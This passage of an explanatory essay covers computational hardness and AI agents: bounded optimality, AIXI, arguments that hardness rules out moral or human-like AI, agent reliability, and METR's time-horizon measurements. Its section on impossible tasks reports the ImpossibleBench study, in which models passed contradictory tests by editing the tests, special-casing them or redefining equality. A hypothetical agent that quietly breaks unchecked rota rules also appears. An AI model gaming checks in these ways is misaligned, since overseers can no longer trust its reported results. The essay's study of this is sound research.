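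Designers also cannot try every program. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for complex agents. They also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, in complex enough environments, the program would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any other program does on the original machine.

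An agent that doesn't know its deadline can run the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it always finishes a program designed for the actual deadline or a later one. The designer still has to supply a good program for each deadline.

### Are people rational given their limits?

*Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* (Lieder, 2020) recounts how psychologists in the 1970s found many systematic errors in human judgment, which led people to question whether humans are rational at all. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed in 2020 that researchers should compare people with the best use of a limited brain. In their theory, called resource rationality, the best of the mental strategies that the brain can carry out is the one with the highest average utility after subtracting a penalty for the thinking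 it requires.

Anchoring is a well-known error in which people's estimates stay too close to their first guess. Suppose a first guess is off by 40, each adjustment halves the error, and a person loses one point for each unit of error that remains. If the person also loses one point per adjustment, it is worth making five, which leaves an error of 1.25. If they lose six points per adjustment, only two are worth making, and the error is still 10. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 by separately varying the penalties for time and for error. As predicted, people adjusted less when the time penalty was high and more when the error penalty was high.

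Experiments like this matter because almost any behavior is optimal under some set of penalties, so a researcher who can choose the penalties after seeing the behavior can explain any result without being able to predict it. Researchers also disagree about which penalties matter. Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, models a penalty for departing from existing beliefs and habits, and uses it to explain confirmation bias and curiosity.

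Hardness results can also help rule out theories of the mind. According to the tractable cognition thesis, which Iris van Rooij defended in 2008, people can only have mental abilities that a brain could exercise in a realistic time. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people judge probabilities by exact inference in Bayesian networks of any shape. Exact inference is NP-hard, so the theory can't be right as it stands. Adding that people only approximate the right answer isn't enough, because approximating it can be NP-hard too. The psychologist could instead limit the theory to networks with low treewidth, and then test whether people do worse as treewidth increases.

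Van Rooij argued that tractability here should mean fixed-parameter tractability, which limits what the thesis can rule out. If people consider only ten yes-or-no variables at once, there are 1,024 combinations, so a hardness result is no objection to the theory. Some authors go further and argue that hardness makes human-level AI impossible, which the next section discusses.

### AIXI and its bounded versions

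Other theorists start with an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and then ask how closely a real one can approach it. The best-known ideal is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It follows the policy π that maximizes

Σ 2^(−length of q) × V(π, q)

The sum runs over all programs q that reproduce what the agent has observed so far, and V(π, q) is the total reward that π would earn in the world that q simulates. Shorter programs get more weight, and a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times as much.

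No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI must identify all the programs that reproduce its observations. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and identifying them would require solving the halting problem. AIXI's behavior also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with some languages AIXI would never try anything new, because it would give great weight to worlds that punish any change in its behavior.

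Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program also estimates its own future reward, and AIXItl follows the one with the highest estimate among those that provably never overestimate. This guarantees that it does at least as well, by this measure, as any such program. But each decision takes about 2ˡ × t steps, so even with a 100-bit limit, it takes about 10³⁰ times as long as the programs it considers. Levin's method for solving 3-SAT has the same drawback.

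In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published a version of AIXI that ordinary computers can run. It considers only worlds that it can predict from a limited number of recent events, and it uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose actions. It learned tic-tac-toe and a very small version of poker from experience alone. Because it no longer considers all computable worlds, AIXI's guarantees don't carry over to it.

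### Uncertainty about one's own calculations

The ambulance program gave the route past the market a 1% chance of being faster, although it may already have had all the data needed to work out which route was faster. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such a judgment, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a theory of probabilities for agents that haven't finished calculating. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices are reasonable if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no fast method can predict certain far-off digits of π, then before the agent computes such a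 digit, its probability that the digit is a 7 should approach 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is far too slow to use, and there is no guarantee of how soon its probabilities become reasonable.

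## Do hardness results rule out general or perfectly moral AI?

Some researchers have used hardness results to argue that certain kinds of AI are impossible, or at least cannot be built for decades. These include machines that always act morally, machines that learn to behave like people, and language models that carry out or check complex tasks. Each argument combines a mathematical result with an assumption about what the machine would have to do, and the assumption is usually weaker than the result.

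### Perfect moral machines

Moral philosophers disagree about what makes an action right. Consequentialists look at its outcomes, deontologists ask whether it follows moral rules, and virtue ethicists look at the agent's character, which develops through experience. Stenseke examined what a machine would have to compute under each view and concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

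1. A perfect moral machine always finds the best action according to its moral theory.
2. Weighing outcomes, following general rules and learning virtue all involve intractable or undecidable problems.
3. No machine can solve every instance of such problems exactly in a realistic time.
4. So no machine can be morally perfect.

Planning, causal inference and strategic reasoning all support the second premise. If the order of actions matters, a care robot that can take each of four actions at most once has 64 possible plans, and one with ten actions has 9,864,100. To compare plans, the robot has to predict their effects, which requires causal inference. It may also have to predict what people will do, which can depend on what they expect the robot to do, and so on. If it considers four models of another agent at each of four levels of this reasoning, it has to solve 256 POMDPs.

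A program can check a plan against some deontological principles in time proportional to the plan's length, while the same check for utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, according to a 2020 result by Felix Lindner and colleagues that Stenseke cites. But a robot following a rule such as "do not harm others" still has to predict which actions would cause harm. Finding the rules that would be best for everyone if everyone followed them is like finding the best Nash equilibrium of a game, which is NP-hard. Learning good behavior from examples can also be NP-hard. If some of the examples contain errors, this is true even when the learner only has to find the best weights for a few features and a threshold for their total.

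The conclusion follows if "perfect" means finding the exact optimum in every case. Stenseke studies exact solutions partly because the moral theories, read strictly, demand the best action, and partly because anyone who accepts approximations has to explain how close is close enough. For example, they would have to say whether a fast method that guarantees a moral value of only 50 is acceptable when the best action has a value of 100.

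Many people would answer that an action can be permissible without being the best one. Stenseke acknowledges this view but leaves it aside. A moral theory can also be correct even if nobody can calculate what it requires, and many consequentialists use their principle only to judge actions and recommend simpler rules for choosing them. A machine that follows such rules will sometimes miss the best action, so it still isn't perfect in Stenseke's sense.

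### The Moral Tractability Thesis

Stenseke also proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis, which extends the tractable cognition thesis (see the previous section) to morality. It holds that moral thinking and behavior are subject to the limits of tractable computation. This implies that a moral theory meant to guide an agent shouldn't require calculations the agent can't do. The thesis could also help people assign blame when a robot causes harm. Lack of computing power is an excuse if no calculation could have revealed the danger in time, but not if the calculation was easy.

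This standard weakens the first premise of the impossibility argument. If morality requires only the best that an agent can do with its time and memory, some program always meets the requirement, just as some program is always bounded-optimal. A machine could then be morally perfect by the standard Stenseke recommends, though its designers might never find the right program.

Limited computing power can even make agents behave better. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each gains more by betraying the other. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, each has a reason to betray in the last round. Knowing that cooperation won't be rewarded there, each also has a reason to betray in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

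### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply hardness to machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. They call the engineer's problem AI-by-Learning:

- *Given:* a maximum program length K and a way to draw examples from a distribution D.
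- *Task:* find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[ A(s) ∈ Bₛ ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a random situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and Bₛ is the set of behaviors that are human-like in s. If two of eight possible behaviors are human-like, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time. The program only has to do slightly better, say 26%, and the engineer is allowed to fail to find such a program most of the time. The margin over chance, ε(n), can shrink as the descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

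Van Rooij and colleagues then argue:

1. AI-by-Learning is intractable.
2. Building human-like AI from real data is at least as hard, because Ingenia has perfect data, may use any present or future method, and knows that a suitable program exists.
3. So it is extremely unlikely that anyone will build human-like AI this way in the next few decades, and systems that seem human-like are only "decoys".

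The proof of the first premise is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of random strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that no fast algorithm can tell which is true, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

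Someone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to decide whether a program exists that labels the strings perfectly. They would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If one of these programs clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists, and if none does, there is very probably no perfect program. Since no fast method can decide this, there can be no fast method for AI-by-Learning either. The difficulty is in finding the program, so the result holds even if the human mind itself does only tractable computations.

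### Which distributions does the proof cover?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes its meaning during the argument. At first it describes how people behave, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time, even one unrelated to people. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn all such distributions, and theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn. Cryptographic functions, for example, are quick to compute but designed so that nobody can predict their outputs from examples.

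If the argument were sound, the same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. Yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs years ago, and telling dark images from bright ones is trivial.

The second premise has the same flaw. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but requiring the method to work for every distribution, not just for human behavior, makes it harder. The hardness of AI-by-Learning therefore gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

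A defender could reply that some human behavior is hard to learn, since people can follow complicated algorithms, including those used for encryption. Guerzhoy points out that people usually need pen and paper for this, and a program might easily learn the algorithm from data that include the written steps. If the data leave out a secret key, no program could predict the encrypted message, but we can infer little from this about whether human behavior in general can be learned.

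To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behavior mathematically. They would also have to rule out learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human behavior, the way some neural networks' assumptions suit images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that general AI can't be learned from data, not that it can be.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original article. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) added an argument from human origins. A physical process produced beings who use language, so if producing such beings is intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

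This argument is inconclusive because hardness concerns how the work grows as instances get larger, while evolution on Earth had to succeed only once. Evolution also took billions of years, so its success doesn't show that engineers could do the same within decades.

### A fixed amount of work per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue from the way language models work. A transformer that reads N tokens, each represented by d numbers, does about N² × d operations to produce the next one, however difficult the question. When they gave a small Llama model prompts of 17 tokens, it always used 109,243,372,873 operations, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or an equation. Their argument has two premises:

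1. A language model's computation is limited to about N² × d operations.
2. Some tasks require more, as the time hierarchy theorem implies.

They conclude that a language model, or an agent based on one, will unavoidably give false answers to such tasks and can't reliably check another agent's answers to them.

The first premise is true of a single token, but an answer can contain thousands of tokens, and the model repeats this computation for each one. Transformers that write polynomially many steps can in theory solve every problem in P, including those that take n³ or n¹⁰⁰ steps.

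Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because the computation in each step is still bounded and because the models can't write enough steps. The first reason fails because total computation grows with the number of steps. The number of steps a model can write is a real constraint, though. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a transformer layer needs far more written tokens when a task chains many operations together. Some tasks, such as printing every string of 100 zeros and ones, need more steps than any machine could complete.

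Outside tools remove much of the remaining limit. A model can write a short program and have an ordinary computer run it for hours. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than a single model, and mention composite systems as a possible remedy. But they also intend their theorem to cover agents, many of which can run programs.

One of the paper's examples doesn't exceed the limit. Multiplying two 100 × 100 tables by the usual method takes a million multiplications. The prompt has to contain the 20,000 numbers in the tables, so N is at least 20,000 and N² alone is at least 400 million.

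Checking an answer can also take much less work than finding it. Suppose an agent multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 tables, A and B, and reports the result C. The usual method takes a billion multiplications, but a test Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 can check C with about three million. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C passes with a probability of at most one half, so its chance of passing 20 tests with new random columns is less than one in a million.

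Sikka and Sikka's main example is checking that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest, which they say requires comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. They assume that the checker uses no bounds or shortcuts. Bellman's method needs only about 420 million steps for 20 cities, and good bounds made it possible to prove that the much larger Swedish tour is the shortest.

### Do people face the same limits?

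People also have limited time and finite brains, so an argument that rules out a capable machine may rule out capable people too. Stenseke can accept this, because nobody is morally perfect, but then the argument gives no reason to prefer a person's moral decisions to a machine's.

Children learn to behave like the people around them within about twenty years, which is a serious problem for van Rooij and colleagues. Children are born with a great deal of useful structure in their brains, but the theorem covers any learning method, including one that starts with the same structure. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thinking is a form of computation. If their theorem applied to actual human behavior, it would therefore imply that children can't learn that behavior in a realistic time either.

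People have a limit similar to Sikka and Sikka's. Few can multiply two six-digit numbers at a glance, but most can do it with pen and paper, and faster with a calculator.

### Good answers to the questions that come up

A delivery company rarely needs proof that its route is the shortest, and a care robot may do its job well without finding the best of ten million plans. But lowering the standard doesn't always help, because finding a good approximation can also be intractable. It also doesn't get around the argument by van Rooij and colleagues, in which the engineer already only has to do better than chance.

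However, all three arguments start from a claim about every possible instance and draw a conclusion about the instances an agent will meet. A care robot may never have more than a few sensible options, and human behavior may be much easier to learn than the distributions in Hirahara's proof. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction. Arguments like Turing's about the halting problem show that every language model must answer some questions wrongly, but those questions may rarely come up.

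The abilities of current AI systems also count against the stronger conclusions. In van Rooij and colleagues' framework, a situation could be the beginning of a text and the behavior the next word. If 50 of 50,000 words would fit, a random choice succeeds once in a thousand tries, and language models do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that performance must fall towards chance as situations get more complex. But their theorem doesn't imply how complex situations would have to be for this to happen, so it can't support a forecast for the next few decades.

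In 2026 an amateur researcher, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the model supplied the main breakthrough and leading mathematicians verified it. The October release that Aaronson described contained solutions to hundreds of other open problems. These results show that language models can do more than simple tasks despite the limit on their work per token, and that computers can check some of their most difficult answers, as Lean did with the proofs that VP and VNP differ. The results don't show that these systems behave like people, since hardly anyone could have produced them.

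No efficient agent can be right about every instance of a problem such as chess on an n × n board, and this doesn't depend on any conjecture. Any polynomial-time program for that problem must fail on infinitely many positions. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the correct answers for those, and the program would be fast and always correct. The failures might still be extremely rare, or occur only on boards far larger than anyone would use.

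## What does hardness imply for the reliability of AI agents?

If P and NP differ, every fast program for an NP-complete problem gives a wrong answer or no answer on infinitely many instances, for the same reason as with generalized chess. Infinitely many failures could mean only one at each input length, but there must be many more than that.

### How many failures are unavoidable?

Suppose some fast program for 3-SAT made at most 1,000 mistakes at each input length. A host could then use it to get the right answer about any dinner party:

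1. Add four conditions, each about three new guests who appear nowhere else. It is always possible to meet these conditions, so they don't change the answer.
2. Write each new condition in all eight possible ways, by choosing "comes" or "stays away" for each of its guests. This gives 8⁴ = 4,096 versions of the problem, all equally long.
3. Run the program on every version and take the more common answer. At most 1,000 of the 4,096 answers are wrong, so the majority is right.

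If the number of mistakes grows polynomially with the input length, the host needs only a few more conditions and the whole procedure still takes polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

This trick relies on 3-SAT instances being easy to rewrite. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) explains that a 1991 theorem by Mitsunori Ogiwara and Osamu Watanabe extends the result to every NP-hard problem. Unless P equals NP, for every polynomial p, any polynomial-time program for such a problem fails on more than p(n) inputs at infinitely many lengths n. Answering "don't know" counts as a failure. Even limiting failures to a somewhat larger number, such as n^(log n), would have consequences that most theorists consider very unlikely.

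The host's procedure is itself a fast program, so if P and NP differ, it must fail on some dinner parties. For those parties, at least half of the rewritten versions get a wrong answer. Voting over an agent's answers to many equivalent forms of a question can therefore reduce its mistakes but can't eliminate them.

The theorem is about the number of failures, but gives no failure rate for the instances an agent will meet. An example from Hemaspaandra and Williams shows that this number may tell us little. Suppose we add about 10,000 meaningless symbols to every 3-SAT instance that is 100 symbols long, and treat inputs without this padding as having no solution. A program that always answers "no" is then wrong on fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰ of all inputs of the new length, yet it is useless to anyone with a real instance. The theorem also gives no number of failures for any particular length,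 and real agents accept inputs only up to some limit, so it doesn't prove that a given agent will ever fail.

An NP-hard problem can be easy to solve when it is small. Ten errands have only about 3.6 million possible orders, and Bellman's method finds the best one in roughly 100,000 steps. The blog post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* argues that even superhuman AI will struggle with everyday tasks such as packing a suitcase, scheduling a meeting or planning errands, because these tasks are NP-hard in general. Commenters replied that a model can call a solver and that nobody needs a perfectly packed suitcase, and they are right about tasks this small. The post's better example is a college registrar who has to fit thousands of students' classes into a timetable. The registrar may work all night without finding out whether a timetable without conflicts exists.

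### Failing without being wrong

Hardness doesn't force an agent to give wrong answers. An agent that looks for a short plan can check each candidate step by step and return only a plan that passes. If it finds none in time, it can report that. Such an agent will sometimes fail to help, but it will never return a faulty plan, provided its description of the task is correct.

If the agent reports that no plan *exists*, it is making a much stronger claim, which may have no short proof. For example, in 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can color the whole numbers from 1 to N red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same color. This is possible for N = 7,824, and a list of the colors fits into less than a kilobyte. It is impossible for N = 7,825, and their SAT solver's proof of this took up about 200 terabytes.

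A claim that a plan is the best one implies that no better plan exists. A language model can write "this is the cheapest route" as easily as "this route costs $412", but a user who adds up the prices can check only the total, not whether a cheaper route exists.

### Reporting how far an answer may be from the best

An agent that can't prove its plan is the best may still be able to prove that the plan is close to the best, by finding a lower bound on the cost of every plan.

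Suppose an agent has to load 13 crates into vans that hold 10 cubic meters each. Six of the crates take up 6 cubic meters each and the other seven take up 1 each, so the total is 43. The agent finds a way to fit them all into six vans.

- Four vans hold only 40 cubic meters, so every plan needs at least five. The agent can report that its plan uses at most one van too many.
- No two of the large crates fit into the same van, so every plan needs at least six. The agent can now report that its plan is the best possible.

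Anyone can check both arguments in a few seconds, without knowing how the agent found its plan. For larger problems, solvers usually compute the bound with linear programming, as in the proof for the Swedish tour.

The optimality gap is the difference between a plan's total distance, time or expense and the lower bound on that total. Solvers often report it as a percentage of the plan's total. If a round of medicine deliveries is 412 km long and the bound is 400 km, the gap is 12 km, or 2.9%. A dispatcher then knows that more computing can save at most 12 km, and can send the van now if an hour's delay would matter more than those 12 km. The real saving may be smaller, or zero, because the bound may be lower than the length of the shortest route, as the earlier bounds for Sweden were.

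Eurasia Review recommends that routing software report the route's cost, the constraints it meets, and a lower bound on the cost that someone else can check. If the software has no bound, it should report that. The same record would suit a language-model agent, but the bound should come from a solver or a checkable argument, not from the model's own estimate. For some problems, no fast method can guarantee a small gap between the cost and the bound, but an agent can still report the gap it reached on a particular instance.

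### Errors that add up

Agents can also fail at long tasks in which every step is easy. If each step succeeds with probability 99% and any mistake ruins the result, an agent completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

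This has nothing to do with computational hardness. It applies equally to an agent that copies 1,000 numbers from one list to another, and a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would not improve the figures in the table.

The usual objection to multiplying error rates across steps is that agents notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, so the agent has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, instead of 37%. A programming agent can often fix its mistakes because it can run its code, read the error message and try again.

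An agent can repair a mistake only if it can recognize and undo it. In Sokoban, it may be unable to do either. Recognizing a bad push means deciding whether the puzzle is still solvable, which is PSPACE-complete. Hardness therefore has a proven link to accumulated error here, since no fast program can recognize every push that makes the puzzle unsolvable unless P equals PSPACE. It is unknown whether the same difficulty explains many of the mistakes that agents overlook in ordinary work.

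Agents at AI companies still need help with long tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

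### How long a task can agents complete?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

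These horizons have grown quickly and have become hard to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few harder tasks remained to show where its limit was. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) also found that correcting one mistake in its analysis lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

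*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence with new tests. These include much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models are better at tasks whose results a program can check, partly because developers can train them on such tasks automatically. But a test design is hard to check because people can't define exactly what makes it good, which is a different difficulty from NP-hardness.

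Success on real work is lower than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. Part of the difference is that METR measures a task's length by how long its testers take, and because they don't know the project beforehand, they may need several times as long as an employee who does. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and don't involve other people.

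OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of the simple model of accumulating errors. If agents made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. The actual rate for the longer tasks was 35%. The test is rough because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and may hand over only the more straightforward long ones. The kind of work made a bigger difference than the doubling in length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users.

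In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a similar departure from the simple model in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. So a fairly small improvement can raise an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, but raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one.

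### Running the same task again

An agent with a 50% success rate might succeed half the time on every task, or always succeed on half the tasks and never on the rest. METR measured this for GPT-5, a model from August 2025 with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

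METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times, but about two thirds did. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore came from something about particular tasks that the model could not handle, rather than from random slips that could happen in any task. We can't tell from METR's figures whether those tasks were computationally too hard, or whether the model lacked some piece of knowledge or misread certain instructions.

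The pattern also limits what users can gain by running an agent repeatedly. If they can reliably check the results, repeated runs could raise the success rate on these tasks from about a half to about two thirds, but the remaining third would need a better agent or a person.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that there are no data on the task lengths at which agents succeed 95% or 99% of the time. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, which would also have to be very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one test in a hundred wrongly rejects correct work, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. It also takes about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time.

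### What do agents do when a task is impossible?

An agent that can't complete a task can stop and say so, guess, or find a way to pass the test without doing the work. The scoring rule affects which of these gets the best score. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing never lowers the agent's score. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing raises the agent's expected score only when it is more than 75% sure of its answer.

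*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models take shortcuts. The researchers took programming tasks with automatic tests and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, an agent might have to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while one test requires the function to reject 7. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

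When one test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on bugs in real software projects, but on only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer that test required, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

Small changes to the setup had large effects:

- On puzzles with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt. It cheated only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. With the same strict prompt, OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time.
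- On the larger software tasks with contradictory tests, the researchers let agents ask for human help and end the attempt. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.
- Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

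These models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The tasks were contradictory, not computationally hard, and an agent could see the contradiction by reading the test. The increase after repeated failures makes it plausible that agents would also take shortcuts on problems that are too hard for them, but the experiment didn't test this. Researchers could test it by giving agents random 3-SAT problems of increasing size, some with solutions and some without, and recording whether they stop, guess or tamper with the checker.

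On some hard problems, an agent has few ways to pass a check without solving the problem. Suppose a hospital asks an agent for a nurses' rota, and a program that the agent can't modify checks every rule. The agent can pass only by finding a valid rota. But if the program checks only that every shift has enough nurses, the agent can pass with a rota that doesn't give nurses the required 11 hours of rest between shifts.

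The instruction that lets an agent stop also needs different wording for hard problems. An agent that has searched for a rota for an hour usually can't tell whether none exists or it just hasn't found one. If the hospital lets the agent stop only when the task is impossible, the agent may keep searching or break a rule without saying so. The hospital could instead let it stop after a fixed time and return its best attempt, with a list of the rules the attempt breaks.

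## What does hardness imply for predicting and checking an agent?

If an agent always took the best action for its goal, anyone who knew its goal and beliefs could in principle work out what it would do, except where several actions were equally good. An agent that approximates is harder to predict because its actions also depend on its heuristics, how much time it has and, if it makes random choices, chance.

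### One goal, opposite actions

Suppose a chess program compares positions by counting material, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. Its queen can take a pawn that an enemy rook protects, or it can make a quiet move that leaves the material even. If the rook then takes the queen, it leaves the back row unguarded, and the program can deliver checkmate there. The program's choice depends on how many moves ahead it looks, counting each side's moves separately:

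| Moves ahead | Value of taking the pawn | Value of the quiet move | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | take the pawn |
| 2 | 1 − 9 = −8 | 0 | quiet move |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | take the pawn |

Looking three moves ahead reveals that the opponent can't afford to take the queen, so the program keeps its extra pawn.

All three versions have the same goal, so knowing the goal isn't enough to predict the move. Inferring the goal from the move is also risky, since someone who saw the second version decline the pawn might conclude that it didn't value pawns. The workshop owner in an earlier section also switched from running a worn machine to repairing it when the plan covered three days instead of two. Even a bounded-optimal program may behave like this, because the best program for a small machine may look only two moves ahead.

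A program with a time limit searches less deeply on a slow or busy computer, so a test on a fast one may not show what it will do in use. The most direct way to predict a program is to run a copy with the same inputs, time limit and random numbers. The time hierarchy theorem implies that, for some programs, no method is much faster. And if the agent acts in the world, nobody knows all its inputs beforehand.

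An agent's result on a long task can depend heavily on chance. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran the same agent eight times on one programming-contest problem. The best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and considerably more computing didn't close the gaps, because each run mostly kept refining the kind of solution it had found early on. They then copied the agent's files at intervals to four new agents with no memory of the earlier conversation, and continued with the most successful one. Over 13 tasks, with the same total computing, this raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered the standard deviation between runs from 0.26 to 0.16.

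Chance also affects some models more than others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran models repeatedly on the same 50 tasks. Results varied between runs on 18% of the tasks for the most consistent model and on 46% for the least consistent.

### Predictable results from unpredictable moves

An agent's results can be easier to predict than its actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers couldn't do this, but they could predict that it would steer games towards a win.

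Suppose you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue could make in every position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your predictions of the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than the ones you expected, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

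In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive, even though you can't predict any of the turns.

This kind of prediction works only when the agent is much better than its task demands. It works for a good driver in a city or a strong chess program against a weak player, but not for a chess program against an equal opponent or a planner that solves about half of the Sokoban puzzles it gets. It also covers only whether the agent reaches its goal. The hospital in the previous section might safely predict that an agent's rota will pass the automatic check, but still not know which of the unchecked rules the rota will break.

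### Do errors become more random as agents think longer?

An agent may fail in the same way every time or differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models each question at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

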